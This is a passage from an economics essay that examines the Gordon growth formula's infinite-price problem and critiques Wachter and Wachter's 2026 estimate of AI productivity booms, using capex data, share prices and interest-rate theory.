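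Durand changed the game so that the average winnings match the Gordon formula. The coin now lands heads with probability r/(1 + r), which is 5.7 percent when r is 6 percent. The player receives D if the first toss is tails, D(1 + g) if the second is also tails, and so on until heads ends the game. The chance of still playing after t tosses is 1/(1 + r)^t, which is also the factor by which investors discount a dividend due in year t. The average winnings are therefore D/(r − g), and like the share price they become infinite once g reaches r.

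The game becomes strange even before that point. On the 5.9 percent growth path, the average winnings are 1,000 times the first payment, but half of this comes from payments after the 735th toss, and the chance of a game lasting that long is about one in four billion billion. Dividends don't depend on a coin, but the arithmetic is the same, and half the value of a share on this path comes from dividends due after the year 2760.

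MBI Deep Dives' *Is valuing SaaS stocks a special form of the Petersburg Paradox?* quotes John Maynard Keynes's reasons for refusing to pay much for the original Petersburg game. One was that Peter, who tosses the coin, would not pay what he owed after a long run of tails. Forty in a row would cost him more than $1 trillion. The size of the economy limits dividends in the same way. Over a century, dividends growing at 5.9 percent a year multiply by 309, while a national income growing at 2 percent multiplies by 7. Dividends that began at 3 percent of national income would exceed all of it before the century ended, so either the rest of the economy must also grow faster or dividend growth must slow.

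Durand concluded that growth shares offer "no great hope of a satisfactory solution" to the problem, a line the investor Benjamin Graham quoted two months later (Graham, 1957). Analysts can still check that their scenario gives a finite price. If booms recur, p(J − 1) must be less than r − g₀, so in the example a boom with J = 2.69 must have an annual probability below 2.4 percent. If there are two permanent growth paths, the faster growth rate must be below the discount rate. If only one boom can occur, its probability needs no such limit, because the price can never exceed the index's value just after the boom.

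Wachter and Wachter impose the same condition on recurring booms in their model of the AI sector. They assume a discount rate of 15 percent for AI companies and no growth outside booms, so the annual probability of a boom by a factor of 2.69 can be at most 8.9 percent if it stays constant forever. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the limit is 5.9 percent.

The limit can be much tighter if investors badly need money when a boom arrives. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models a sudden leap in AI that makes AI's owners rich and cuts other investors' consumption by a quarter. Those investors then value a dollar about three times as much, and the dividends of AI shares also roughly triple, so each leap multiplies the value of those dividends to them by about ten. In the simplest version of the model, without extinction risk, the price of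 AI shares becomes infinite once the chance of a leap reaches about 1.2 percent a year.

Uncertainty about growth can make a price infinite even when average growth is modest. In *Learning, Structural Instability and Present Value Calculations*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) show that if investors consider several permanent growth rates possible, the price is finite only if each rate, however unlikely, gives a finite price.

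The same thing happens when investors estimate growth from past data and allow for error with a normal distribution, because its upper tail never reaches zero. Suppose they estimate 2 percent growth with a standard error of 1 point, and discount at 6 percent. The chance that true growth exceeds 6 percent is about 1 in 30,000. The present value of each year's expected dividend shrinks for about 400 years, and the dividends over that period are together worth about 27 times today's dividend. After that the present values grow forever, so their sum is infinite. No real investor bases a price on dividends four centuries away, so the infinite answer is a sign that the assumption of permanent growth has failed.

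### Booms that end

Letting growth slow down removes the infinity, but it can also greatly change the probability. If the fast path grew at 5.9 percent for only a hundred years and then returned to 2 percent, the index would be worth 113 times dividends on that path instead of 1,000. The probability needed to justify a price of 94 would then rise from 7 percent to 79 percent. Even if the fast growth lasted two hundred years, the required probability would be 41 percent.

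A boom of limited length can also grow faster than the discount rate, which a permanent one cannot. If dividends grow at a rate h for N years and at g₀ afterwards, the price-dividend ratio is

P/D = (1 − xᴺ)/(r − h) + xᴺ/(r − g₀), where x = (1 + h)/(1 + r).

The first part is the value of dividends during the boom, and the second is the value of all later dividends. The table uses the same discount rate and normal growth rate as before, and assumes that the boom either starts now or never happens.

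| Dividend growth in the boom | Length of the boom | Dividends at the end, compared with normal growth | P/D if the boom is certain | Probability that fits a P/D of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 years | 4.5 times | 80 | No probability fits |
| 10% | 30 years | 9.6 times | 127 | 68% |
| 10% | 40 years | 20.5 times | 195 | 41% |
| 20% | 10 years | 5.1 times | 104 | 87% |
| 20% | 15 years | 11.4 times | 200 | 40% |
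| 20% | 20 years | 25.8 times | 377 | 20% |

Two decades of 10 percent growth would be extraordinary for a broad index, but the price would be too high even if investors were sure of it. This is partly because they would have to wait for the gains. Thirty years of 10 percent growth leaves dividends at 9.6 times what they would otherwise have been, but the delay makes the boom worth only as much as an immediate 5.1-fold increase. If the thirty-year boom has not started and could begin in any year, the single-boom formula gives it a chance of about 8.4 percent a year.

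There are good reasons to expect any boom in dividends to fade. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto point out that success attracts competitors, who push a company's growth back towards that of the whole economy. Pesaran and colleagues found five breaks in the behaviour of US dividends between 1872 and 2003, three of them between 1911 and 1930, so even a whole market's growth does not follow one constant process. They also show that the infinite price disappears if dividends rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. But this assumption rules out a boom, because the percentage growth rate then falls every year.

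Eisdorfer and Giaccotto improve on the Gordon formula by letting growth drift back towards a long-run rate. The price is then finite as long as the long-run rate is low enough, however fast growth is in the short run. They describe this condition as much less restrictive than the Gordon formula's, and in one of their cases the limit on long-run growth rises from 3.7 to 7.2 percent. That comparison overstates the improvement, because 3.7 percent is the interest rate on safe assets and the other 3.5 points are compensation for risk, which an ordinary discount rate for shares already includes.

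Recurring booms can also raise expected dividend growth above the discount rate for a limited time without making the price infinite. If booms of 2.69 could arrive only during the next fifty years, their chance would have to be 2.8 percent a year to justify a price of 94, compared with 1.7 percent if they could arrive forever. With a thirty-year window, the chance would have to be 3.8 percent a year, and dividends would grow by an average of 8.3 percent a year during the window, which is more than the discount rate. Wachter and Wachter rely on a limited window when they assume a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of two years around the end of the decade. If that chance were permanent, their AI companies would have an infinite value.

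## Wachter and Wachter's 2026 estimate for AI

Wachter and Wachter estimate the size of an AI boom from technology companies' spending on chips and data centres, and the frequency of such booms after 2030 from the price of the S&P 500. Only the frequency estimate uses the Gordon formula.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works for the investment firm Point72, wanted an alternative to estimates that add up AI's effects on individual tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu made such an estimate in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Companies that believed this would have little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so either the spending is a mistake or the estimate is too low.

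### The size of a boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Their combined capital spending was about $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023. It has risen every year since and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion, or 3.4 percent of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter interpret the increase as a response to a jump in AI productivity shortly before 2024, and calculate how large the jump must have been to justify the spending.

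Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each depends on productivity, z, and capital, K:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A boom multiplies the AI sector's z by J but leaves its K unchanged, so companies have fewer data centres than they could profitably use. They build more until another dollar of capital earns only enough to cover its cost. Wachter and Wachter put this cost at 40 cents a year, based on a 15 percent return for investors plus 25 percent depreciation, since they assume that chips last about four years. With this production function, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to z, so if they multiply their capital by some factor, an observer can infer that productivity rose by the same factor. The 15 percent return does not affect the result as long as it is the same before and after the boom.

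To get from spending to capital, they assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out that year. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, there must have been 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. After the boom, companies want 620J. They reach that level in the first year, and in each of the next three years they replace the quarter that wears out. Setting the cost of all this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 gives

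620(J − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620J = 2,452,

so J = 2.69.

The total matches by construction, but the yearly amounts are very different.

| Year | Spending by the five companies | Spending in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $1,202 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $417 billion |
| 2026 | $755 billion (forecast) | $417 billion |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion (estimate) | $417 billion |

Equipment bought early will have partly worn out by the end of 2027. If we add up real investment year by year, with a quarter of the capital wearing out annually, the companies will own about $2.16 trillion of capital by then, or 3.5 times what they had in 2022. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter put J between 3.4 and 5.0 if companies do most of their catching up late in the period.

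The companies had spent a quarter of the $2,452 billion by the end of 2025. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and companies' statements about demand. If 2027 spending turned out no higher than 2026 spending, J would be 2.38.

So far, forecasts have risen instead. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) puts the five companies' 2026 spending at about $799 billion. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the October guidance for four of them, excluding Oracle, at $720–740 billion, compared with Wachter and Wachter's $690 billion for the same four. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre companies. Using $799 billion for 2026 and $1,163 billion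 for 2027 raises J only to 2.8.

Assumptions about the starting capital have a larger effect. The 2022 figure includes Amazon's warehouses, offices and older cloud services. If half of it was unrelated to AI, and the companies kept spending that amount on other things, J would be about 4.4.

Slower depreciation lowers the estimate. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh separates a data centre's buildings and power supply, which last for decades, from its computing equipment. This distinction gives an average depreciation rate of about 15 percent and a J of 2.22. Wachter and Wachter report this but keep 2.69, because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity that should not depend on depreciation conventions. This defence is weak because 2.69 itself depends on their assumption that equipment lasts four years.

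### Two coin flips

The spending data end in 2027, and Wachter and Wachter have no comparable evidence for later years, so they assume a 50 percent chance that another boom of the same size arrives in 2029, and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios, which they call moderate, transformative and singularity.

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI productivity compared with before the first boom | GDP added by AI | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
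|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. Jessica Wachter said in June that "nobody knows" what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics*, 2026).

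A 50 percent chance of a boom each year is a strong forecast. It implies a 75 percent chance of at least one more boom within the two-year window, and would imply 94 percent if the window lasted four years. Someone who had no idea when a boom might come would have no reason to favour 2029 and 2030. Wachter said the window lasts two years because many industry forecasts run to the early 2030s.

The paper also cites forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans. In March 2026 the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2028, with the middle half of forecasts running from late 2026 to 2031. These dates fit the window well. The results of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers fit it much less well, putting the chance that machines outperform humans at every task at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Neither source covered a 2.69-fold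 rise in the productivity of AI companies.

Some industry leaders expect more than the singularity scenario. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion a year. That is about 22 times the output they project for the AI sector at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms. Elon Musk predicted in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years, whereas in the singularity scenario it grows 58 percent by 2030.

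Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail risks. This effectively rejects the coin flips, because the paper gives the two larger scenarios a combined probability of 75 percent. The moderate scenario has better support, since it relies only on the spending data and the model. But it also implies a slump, because companies would need to spend only $441 billion a year to maintain their capital after 2030, about 60 percent less than the estimate for 2027. Wachter expects that people would find this outcome disappointing and that investment would slow massively.

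### What the booms add to GDP

A 2.69-fold rise in AI productivity adds only about 5 percent to GDP because the AI sector starts small. Wachter and Wachter infer its size from its capital. In their model, each dollar of AI capital earns 40 cents a year and capital receives a third of output, so $620 billion of capital implies output of roughly $740 billion, or 3.1 percent of the economy. Multiplying 3.1 percent by 2.69 gives 8.3 percent, an increase of 5.2 points. The published figure of 5.4 is slightly higher because companies build a little extra capacity in case of later booms.

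Wachter told The Capitol Forum that people on X had somewhat misunderstood the paper, and stressed that the 2.7-fold increase applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. In the moderate scenario, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, on top of the roughly 19 percent that the economy would grow anyway over those seven years. She compared AI's contribution to the information technology boom of the 1990s.

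The GDP figures are probably too low in one respect, because the model has no spillovers. If cheaper AI made hospitals or builders more productive, the figures would not include the gain. Wachter agreed in June that this omission makes the figures an underestimate.

However, 2030 is optimistic, at least for the larger scenarios, because the figures assume that companies have finished building all the capital they want. When a boom arrives, the sector's output rises by 93 percent at first and reaches the full 169 percent only once capital has caught up. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies close a third of the gap each year from 2029, so much of the effect of a boom in 2030 would come later.

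The 2030 results depend little on share prices. If we set the probability of a boom after 2030 to zero, which removes the Gordon formula from the calculation, the three scenarios still add about 5, 19 and 57 percent to GDP. A forecaster who distrusts the formula can still use these results, though they depend on the spending data, the size of the AI sector and the coin flips.

### The Gordon step

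Share prices enter the model to determine p*, the yearly probability of a boom from 2030 onwards. As an earlier section explained, the S&P 500's dividend yield of 1.06 percent and a discount rate of about 8 percent give an implied growth rate of about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI booms:

p* × (2.69 − 1) = 0.07

This gives p* of about 4 percent, which they call a "back-of-the-envelope" probability.

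The paper's abstract also reports expected long-term growth of approximately 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter calculate this figure by multiplying p* by 1.69. This reverses the step above and, apart from rounding, returns the growth rate they started with, so the figure is not a separate finding.

The table shows how p* changes under other defensible assumptions. The last column gives the chance that no boom happens in the twenty years after 2030.

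| Assumption | Discount rate | Growth that booms must explain | p* | Chance of no boom in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's calculation | 8% | 6.9% | 4.1%, rounded to 4% | 44% |
| Discount rate not rounded up | 7.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 45% |
| Equity premium of 4% instead of 5% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 51% |
| Normal growth of 2.5% subtracted | 8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 59% |
| Net buybacks of 1.5% subtracted | 8% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 52% |
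| Lower premium, normal growth and buybacks together | 6.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 82% |

Each of these changes is modest, but together they reduce p* by three quarters because they all subtract from the same 7 percent. Wachter's *AI transition calculator* offers a downloadable spreadsheet in which readers can try other values.

Subtracting normal growth has the largest effect of any single change and is the hardest to argue against. The paper includes normal growth of 2.5 percent a year when it calculates interest rates and the 19 percent that the economy would grow without AI. The Gordon step leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that the dividends of America's largest companies would never grow without AI booms. Wachter and Wachter justify this omission on the grounds that normal growth is small compared with a boom. That is reasonable for a 2.69-fold jump in a single year, but the long-run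 average is 7 percent a year, and normal growth would make up more than a third of that.

A larger boom size J lowers p*. With the same 6.9 percent of growth to explain, p* is 5.7 percent if J = 2.22 and 2.1 percent if J = 4.4. Uncertainty about the spending data thus doubles the range of p*, even with the discount rate held fixed.

### AI's share of dividends and the timing of booms

Two further problems bias p* in opposite directions. First, Wachter and Wachter treat the implied growth rate of the whole index's dividends as the growth rate of the AI sector alone. If AI companies pay only a small part of those dividends, they have to grow faster than the index, and p* is too low.

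Suppose that AI companies pay a fifth of the dividends, that the rest grow at 2.5 percent a year, and that investors discount all dividends at 8 percent. The ordinary companies would be worth about 18 times their dividends. For the whole index to trade at 94 times, the AI companies would have to trade at about 400 times theirs, which requires a p* of 4.6 percent instead of 4.1. The increase is small because the value of AI companies would become infinite at a p* of 4.7 percent, so no assumption about their share of dividends can raise p* beyond that.

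The other problem is that the Gordon formula spreads growth evenly over all future years, while in the paper's scenarios much of it happens before 2030. The two coin flips multiply AI productivity by 3.4 on average. If investors expect this, part of today's price reflects the booms of 2029 and 2030, and later booms account for less of it. If we keep the paper's assumption that the whole index grows like the AI sector, allowing for the coin flips lowers p* from 4.1 percent to about 3 percent.

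The first boom may matter even more. Wachter said in June that the companies' earnings have to rise by roughly the same factor as their productivity, and that this should happen by 2030. If none of this increase has reached dividends yet, investors should expect dividends to be about nine times higher by 2030, averaging over the coin flips. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that growth alone would justify a price of 94 times dividends, and p* would fall to almost zero.

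It is unrealistic to expect the whole index to pay nine times the dividends by 2030. If AI companies pay only a fifth of the dividends, and the booms up to 2030 affect only that fifth, p* is 3.6 percent. This is close to the original estimate, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. A different share would give a different answer, and the paper contains no estimate of the share.

Wachter and Wachter also use a discount rate of 8 percent to infer growth from the index, but 15 percent to value the AI sector that supposedly produces this growth. Their slides show that, at 15 percent and a p* of 4 percent, AI companies would trade at about 14 times earnings. The S&P 500 traded at nearly 29 times earnings in early 2026, so AI companies would be much cheaper than the market whose high price they are meant to explain. At a discount rate of 10 percent, AI companies would trade at 34 times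 earnings, which Wachter and Wachter put at the upper edge of the plausible range. The calculation is therefore more consistent if investors require a return of about 10 percent from AI companies.

### The paths to 2050

All of the paper's projections beyond 2030 depend on p*. Wachter and Wachter simulate 10,000 possible futures, starting from each of the three scenarios and giving every year a 4 percent chance of a boom. No boom occurs in 44 percent of these futures, which equals 0.96^20.

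In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of about 30 percent to GDP by 2050, and the middle 80 percent of outcomes run from 5 to 58 percent. The average is misleading because almost no path ends near it. The gain stays at 5 percent if there is no boom after 2030, and reaches 20 percent with one boom and 58 percent with two. The chances of no boom, exactly one, and two or more are about 44, 37 and 19 percent, so the most likely outcome is no further gain after 2030.

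The average is also very sensitive to p*. If p* is 1 percent, as in the last row of the sensitivity table, the expected gain by 2050 in the moderate scenario is about 9 percent instead of 30 percent.

In the singularity scenario, the average gain by 2050 is 231 percent, and the middle 80 percent of outcomes range from 58 to 440 percent. AI makes up 57 percent of the economy on average. Most of the difference from the moderate scenario comes from the coin flips. Two extra booms before 2030 make the AI sector about seven times larger, and each later boom multiplies that larger sector.

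Wachter and Wachter also extend the calculation to 2110, when expected AI productivity is 194 times its 2030 level. They caution against reading such numbers as forecasts, because p* is less precisely identified than the booms expected before 2030. The paper's results for interest rates and the equity premium also depend on p*.

### Are the companies overinvesting?

The estimate of 2.69 assumes that companies invest rationally. When a caller asked Wachter in June whether she was assuming this, she said that was "absolutely true" and added that it would be a problem for the argument if companies were investing without thinking about the future.

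Wachter and Wachter discuss two reasons for overinvestment. One is a bubble like that of the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Customers might likewise turn out to be unwilling to pay for more AI. The other is a race in which each company hopes to win most of the market. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competitors for a single large prize can together spend more than is best for the group. If five companies each build enough data centres to dominate the market, there will be too many in total, even if each company's plan makes sense on its own.

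To test the second explanation, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied productivity jump is high even for individual companies.

But this test cannot distinguish higher productivity from a larger market share. The result is the same whether a company triples its capital because its technology has become three times as productive or because it expects to take its rivals' customers. If all five companies expect to take customers from each other, at least some must be wrong. Oracle's high figure may reflect an expected gain in market share, since it had by far the smallest capital spending of the five in 2022 and its plans depend on a few large AI contracts.

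The May slides describe the estimate as a lower bound in one place and an upper bound in another. Both can be right. The figure of 2.69 is a lower bound on the boom managers believe in, because companies that expect more than the minimum return must believe in a larger one. If the managers are too optimistic, it is an upper bound on the true increase in productivity. The true increase matters more to a forecaster, and the slides add a third way managers could be wrong about it, which is that AI systems may stop improving as companies make them larger.

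Companies might also invest too little, either because managers are cautious or because a company with a monopoly holds back capacity to keep prices high. In either case, the true boom would be larger than one would infer from their spending. Wachter thinks a monopoly is unlikely for now because she sees companies "viciously competing".

Wachter defended the assumption that companies invest sensibly. She argued that the largest American companies had allocated capital quite successfully over about the past twenty years, despite some mistakes. Teddy Downey, who interviewed her for the Capitol Forum, countered that these companies had grown mainly by buying competitors, and that almost everything Meta had tried apart from Instagram and WhatsApp had failed. Wachter replied that the moderate scenario already allows for disappointment, and that a worse outcome was possible but unlikely. Earlier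 in the interview, she had warned against learning too much from the fibre-optic bust, since the cables are in use today and companies can also invest too little.

The estimate assumes that companies earn back the cost of their investment, but many of the telecommunications companies did not, even though their cables eventually benefited the economy. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, calls such episodes useful bubbles because society gains even if investors lose money. That gain to society does not support the estimate, because the Gordon formula bases the price on the dividends investors receive.

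In August, Wachter said concerns about AI spending were likely overblown. She pointed to the growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy computing power from these companies, as proof that people will pay for AI. That growth is good evidence that AI has customers, but weaker evidence for a 2.7-fold rise in earnings by 2030, because the cost of providing the service can grow as fast as revenue.

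Many shareholders had become less confident by the autumn. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion or so in market value the day after they reported their third-quarter results, although they remained highly profitable. Fitzgerald notes that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had negative free cash flow for the quarter, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

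This disagreement matters to the estimate because the boom size of 2.69 comes from managers and the 7 percent from shareholders. Shareholders who believe that companies are wasting money expect a boom smaller than 2.69, so the index price would have to reflect either more frequent booms or growth from other sources. With a boom size of 1.5, for example, p* would be about 14 percent a year. Doubts about AI spending would therefore raise the estimated chance of a boom, as long as the index stayed at 94 times dividends and the analyst still attributed all of its growth to AI.

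## Faster growth also changes the discount rate

The calculations so far hold the discount rate fixed however much growth investors expect. Wachter and Wachter use 8 percent whether the chance of a boom is 1 percent a year or 4 percent. But the discount rate includes the real interest rate, and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. Faster expected growth therefore raises both r and g in the Gordon formula, and the effect on share prices depends on which rises more.

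Basil Halperin, who wrote *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* with Chow and Mazlish, said in a podcast interview that higher growth "might push stocks up. It also might not" (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI will affect the natural rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026).

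### The Ramsey rule

Suppose someone can save a dollar today and receive 1 + r dollars in a year. If their spending will grow by g in the meantime, an extra dollar will be worth less to them next year, because they will already have bought the things they wanted most. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by about θ percent for each 1 percent rise in spending. People are also impatient, so they discount next year's enjoyment at a rate ρ. Saving one more dollar is just worthwhile when

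1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ,

which for small rates is approximately

r = ρ + θg.

Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg, an increase in expected growth (g) from 2 to 7 percent raises the interest rate (r) from 4 to 9 percent if ρ is 2 percent and θ is 1. If θ is 2, the interest rate rises from 6 to 16 percent.

A high θ means people strongly prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. Its inverse, 1/θ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. If θ is 2, the elasticity is 0.5, so when the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people postpone some spending and their spending grows half a percentage point faster.

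Cochrane (2018), in *stock gyrations*, notes that growth raises the return on new capital. Companies that borrow also push up interest rates. Halperin gives the example of Meta, which had recently sold about $27 billion of bonds.

### The Gordon formula with a changing interest rate

To see what this does to share prices, leave out the equity premium for a moment and replace r in the Gordon formula with ρ + θg. The dividend yield becomes ρ + θg − g, so

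P/D = 1/(ρ + (θ − 1)g).

The table shows the price-dividend ratio when ρ is 2 percent.

| Growth (g) | θ = 0.5 (elasticity 2) | θ = 1 (elasticity 1) | θ = 2 (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 3% | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 4% | No finite price | 50 | 17 |
| 7% | No finite price | 50 | 11 |

When θ is 1, each extra point of growth adds a point to the interest rate, and the two cancel. When θ is 2, faster growth lowers share prices. People want to spend some of their future wealth now, so they try to sell shares. But somebody has to hold every share, so the price falls until the return is high enough to persuade people to keep them. When θ is 0.5, the interest rate rises by only half as much as growth, so the price rises with growth and becomes infinite when growth reaches 4 percent.

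The growth rate inferred from a price therefore depends on θ. With the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio at 94 and ρ at 2 percent, the formula implies that dividends will grow by about 1.9 percent a year if θ is 0.5 and shrink by about 0.9 percent a year if θ is 2. If θ is 1, no growth rate fits the price. Adding a constant equity premium to ρ changes these numbers but not whether faster growth raises or lowers the price.

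Higher growth lowers average share prices if the elasticity is less than one, since θ is then greater than one. Chow and colleagues mistakenly write that this happens if the elasticity is greater than one. Their example is right, however. They cite an estimate of 0.1, based on how people choose mortgages, and conclude that good news about growth would make share prices fall sharply. The mistake also doesn't affect their broader point that growth has an ambiguous effect on share prices. That ambiguity is one of four reasons they give for using interest rates instead of share prices to forecast transformative AI. The others concern extinction and which companies would earn the profits.

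The dividing line is at θ = 1 only if dividends grow at the same rate as consumption (household spending). In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) let dividends grow λ times as fast as consumption, which makes the dividend yield ρ + (θ − λ)g, apart from adjustments for risk. If θ is 2 and λ is 3, a one-percentage-point rise in consumption growth adds two points to the interest rate and three to dividend growth, so share prices rise.

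### Estimates of the elasticity

Cochrane puts θ between about 0.5 and 2 and says economists disagree strongly about the exact value. In February 2018, when share prices had fallen despite good economic news, he thought θ was probably above 1 in that case. If so, stronger growth could itself have caused the fall.

Chow and colleagues point out that macroeconomists usually assume an elasticity of intertemporal substitution below 1, while financial economists usually assume one above 1. The two groups are trying to explain different facts. Macroeconomists look at how consumption responds to interest rates. In the lecture slides *Prices of Uncertainty and Long-Run Risk*, Li (2018) gives the argument for a low value, which is that real interest rates move a lot while expected consumption growth hardly moves. Li also notes that earlier estimates ranged from near zero (Hall) to near one (Hansen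 and Singleton).

The long-run risks model, a popular explanation of why share prices move so much, is that prices respond to slow changes in the average growth of consumption and in how uncertain that growth is. The model works only if the elasticity is above 1, because otherwise good news about growth would lower prices and greater uncertainty would raise them. But this is a reason to assume a high elasticity only if the model is right, and Beeler and Campbell (2009) document several problems with it. For example, in the model's original version, share prices should predict consumption and dividend growth well over long periods, but in the data they do not.

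Two recent studies used forecasts from the survey firm Consensus Economics but estimated θ on opposite sides of 1. Chow and colleagues compared changes in forecasts of ten-year growth with changes in ten-year real interest rates. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds for some countries, and with ordinary bond yields minus forecast inflation for a larger group. Their estimates of θ range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2. Gormsen and Lazarus compared forecasts of growth with forecasts of real interest rates in 12 developed countries between 1990 and 2023. After controlling for stock market uncertainty, they found a θ of about 2, or an elasticity of 0.5.

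Chow and colleagues' estimate of θ may be too low, because changes in growth forecasts are small and noisy, and this noise biases the estimate towards zero. In their regressions on changes, expected growth explains at most a tenth of the movement in real interest rates. Gormsen and Lazarus's estimate may be too high, because the professional forecasters they rely on might use a textbook model to derive interest rates from growth. In that case the regression would recover the textbook's θ instead of the public's. Gormsen and Lazarus acknowledge this, but reply that many of the forecasters work for large financial institutions that help to set prices. Their estimate also fell when they used three-year changes instead of levels, and they suspect measurement error is the cause.

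The mortgage estimate is hard to apply to a whole economy. An elasticity of 0.1 means θ is 10. With ρ at 2 percent and growth at 2 percent, the Ramsey rule would give a real interest rate of 22 percent. Uncertainty about the future lowers interest rates by making people save more, but it would have to lower them by nearly 20 percentage points to match observed rates.

One can also measure how share prices move when growth forecasts change, without using the elasticity. Gormsen and Lazarus did this with three-year returns. In the United States, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a return about 1.5 percentage points lower, but the standard error was 14 points, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Across all the countries in their sample, the return was about 17 points higher, which was only marginally significant. Both estimates are far below the Gordon formula's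 prediction that, at a fixed discount rate, a permanent one-point rise in growth doubles the price of an index with a 2 percent yield. Higher interest rates may have offset much of the effect of higher growth, or investors may not have expected the growth to last.

Share prices responded much more clearly to the part of interest rate changes that neither growth nor uncertainty could explain. A one-point rise in this part lowered US returns by about 19 points over three years. Since 1990, it has also accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in how far share valuations changed across the G7, although that is only seven countries. Changes in the total real interest rate explained essentially none of those differences.

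### Growth that leaves interest rates alone

The Ramsey rule assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that this may not hold if growth brings better products. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI improved future goods so much that a dollar bought more enjoyment than it does today, people would want to save more, and interest rates could fall.

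Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, and add that it could also break if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. Growth that makes everyone richer by the same proportion would then give nobody a reason to save less, so the interest rate would not change. Faster growth would raise share prices by as much as the Gordon formula predicts with a fixed discount rate.

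The gains from AI might also be very unequal. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation transfers wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are richer when AI arrives control more of them. Interest rates rise substantially before then. By contrast, in a later Maresca paper, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

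A lower interest rate wouldn't necessarily raise share prices, because the equity premium in the later paper rises from 6 to over 20 percent. If those conditions lasted and dividends grew at the same 11 percent as the economy, the dividend yield would be at least 9 percent, so shares would trade at no more than about 11 times dividends.

### Interest rates and the equity premium in Wachter and Wachter's model

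Wachter and Wachter estimate the long-run boom probability, p*, taking the required return as given, as if global investors would supply any amount of capital at that return. They use a different model to work out what booms would do to interest rates and the equity premium. In that model, a representative investor with an elasticity of 1 consumes everything the economy provides.

With an elasticity of 1, the value of all future consumption is always 49.5 times this year's consumption, whether booms never happen or have a 4 percent chance each year. The middle column of the table above shows 50 instead, a small difference due to yearly compounding. An observer in this model would therefore learn nothing about the boom probability from the price. A ratio of 94 would only mean that investors were more patient, with ρ close to 1 percent.

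The S&P 500 is a claim to dividends rather than to all consumption, so its price could still contain information that the model leaves out. But Wachter and Wachter don't model that difference. Their estimate of p* relies on the price moving with expected growth, and in their second model the price doesn't.

In the second model, booms affect the required return instead. The table shows results for a risk aversion of 3, the case in the paper's abstract. Every row but the first assumes a 4 percent chance of a boom each year.

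| Economy | Safe interest rate | Equity premium | Total required return |
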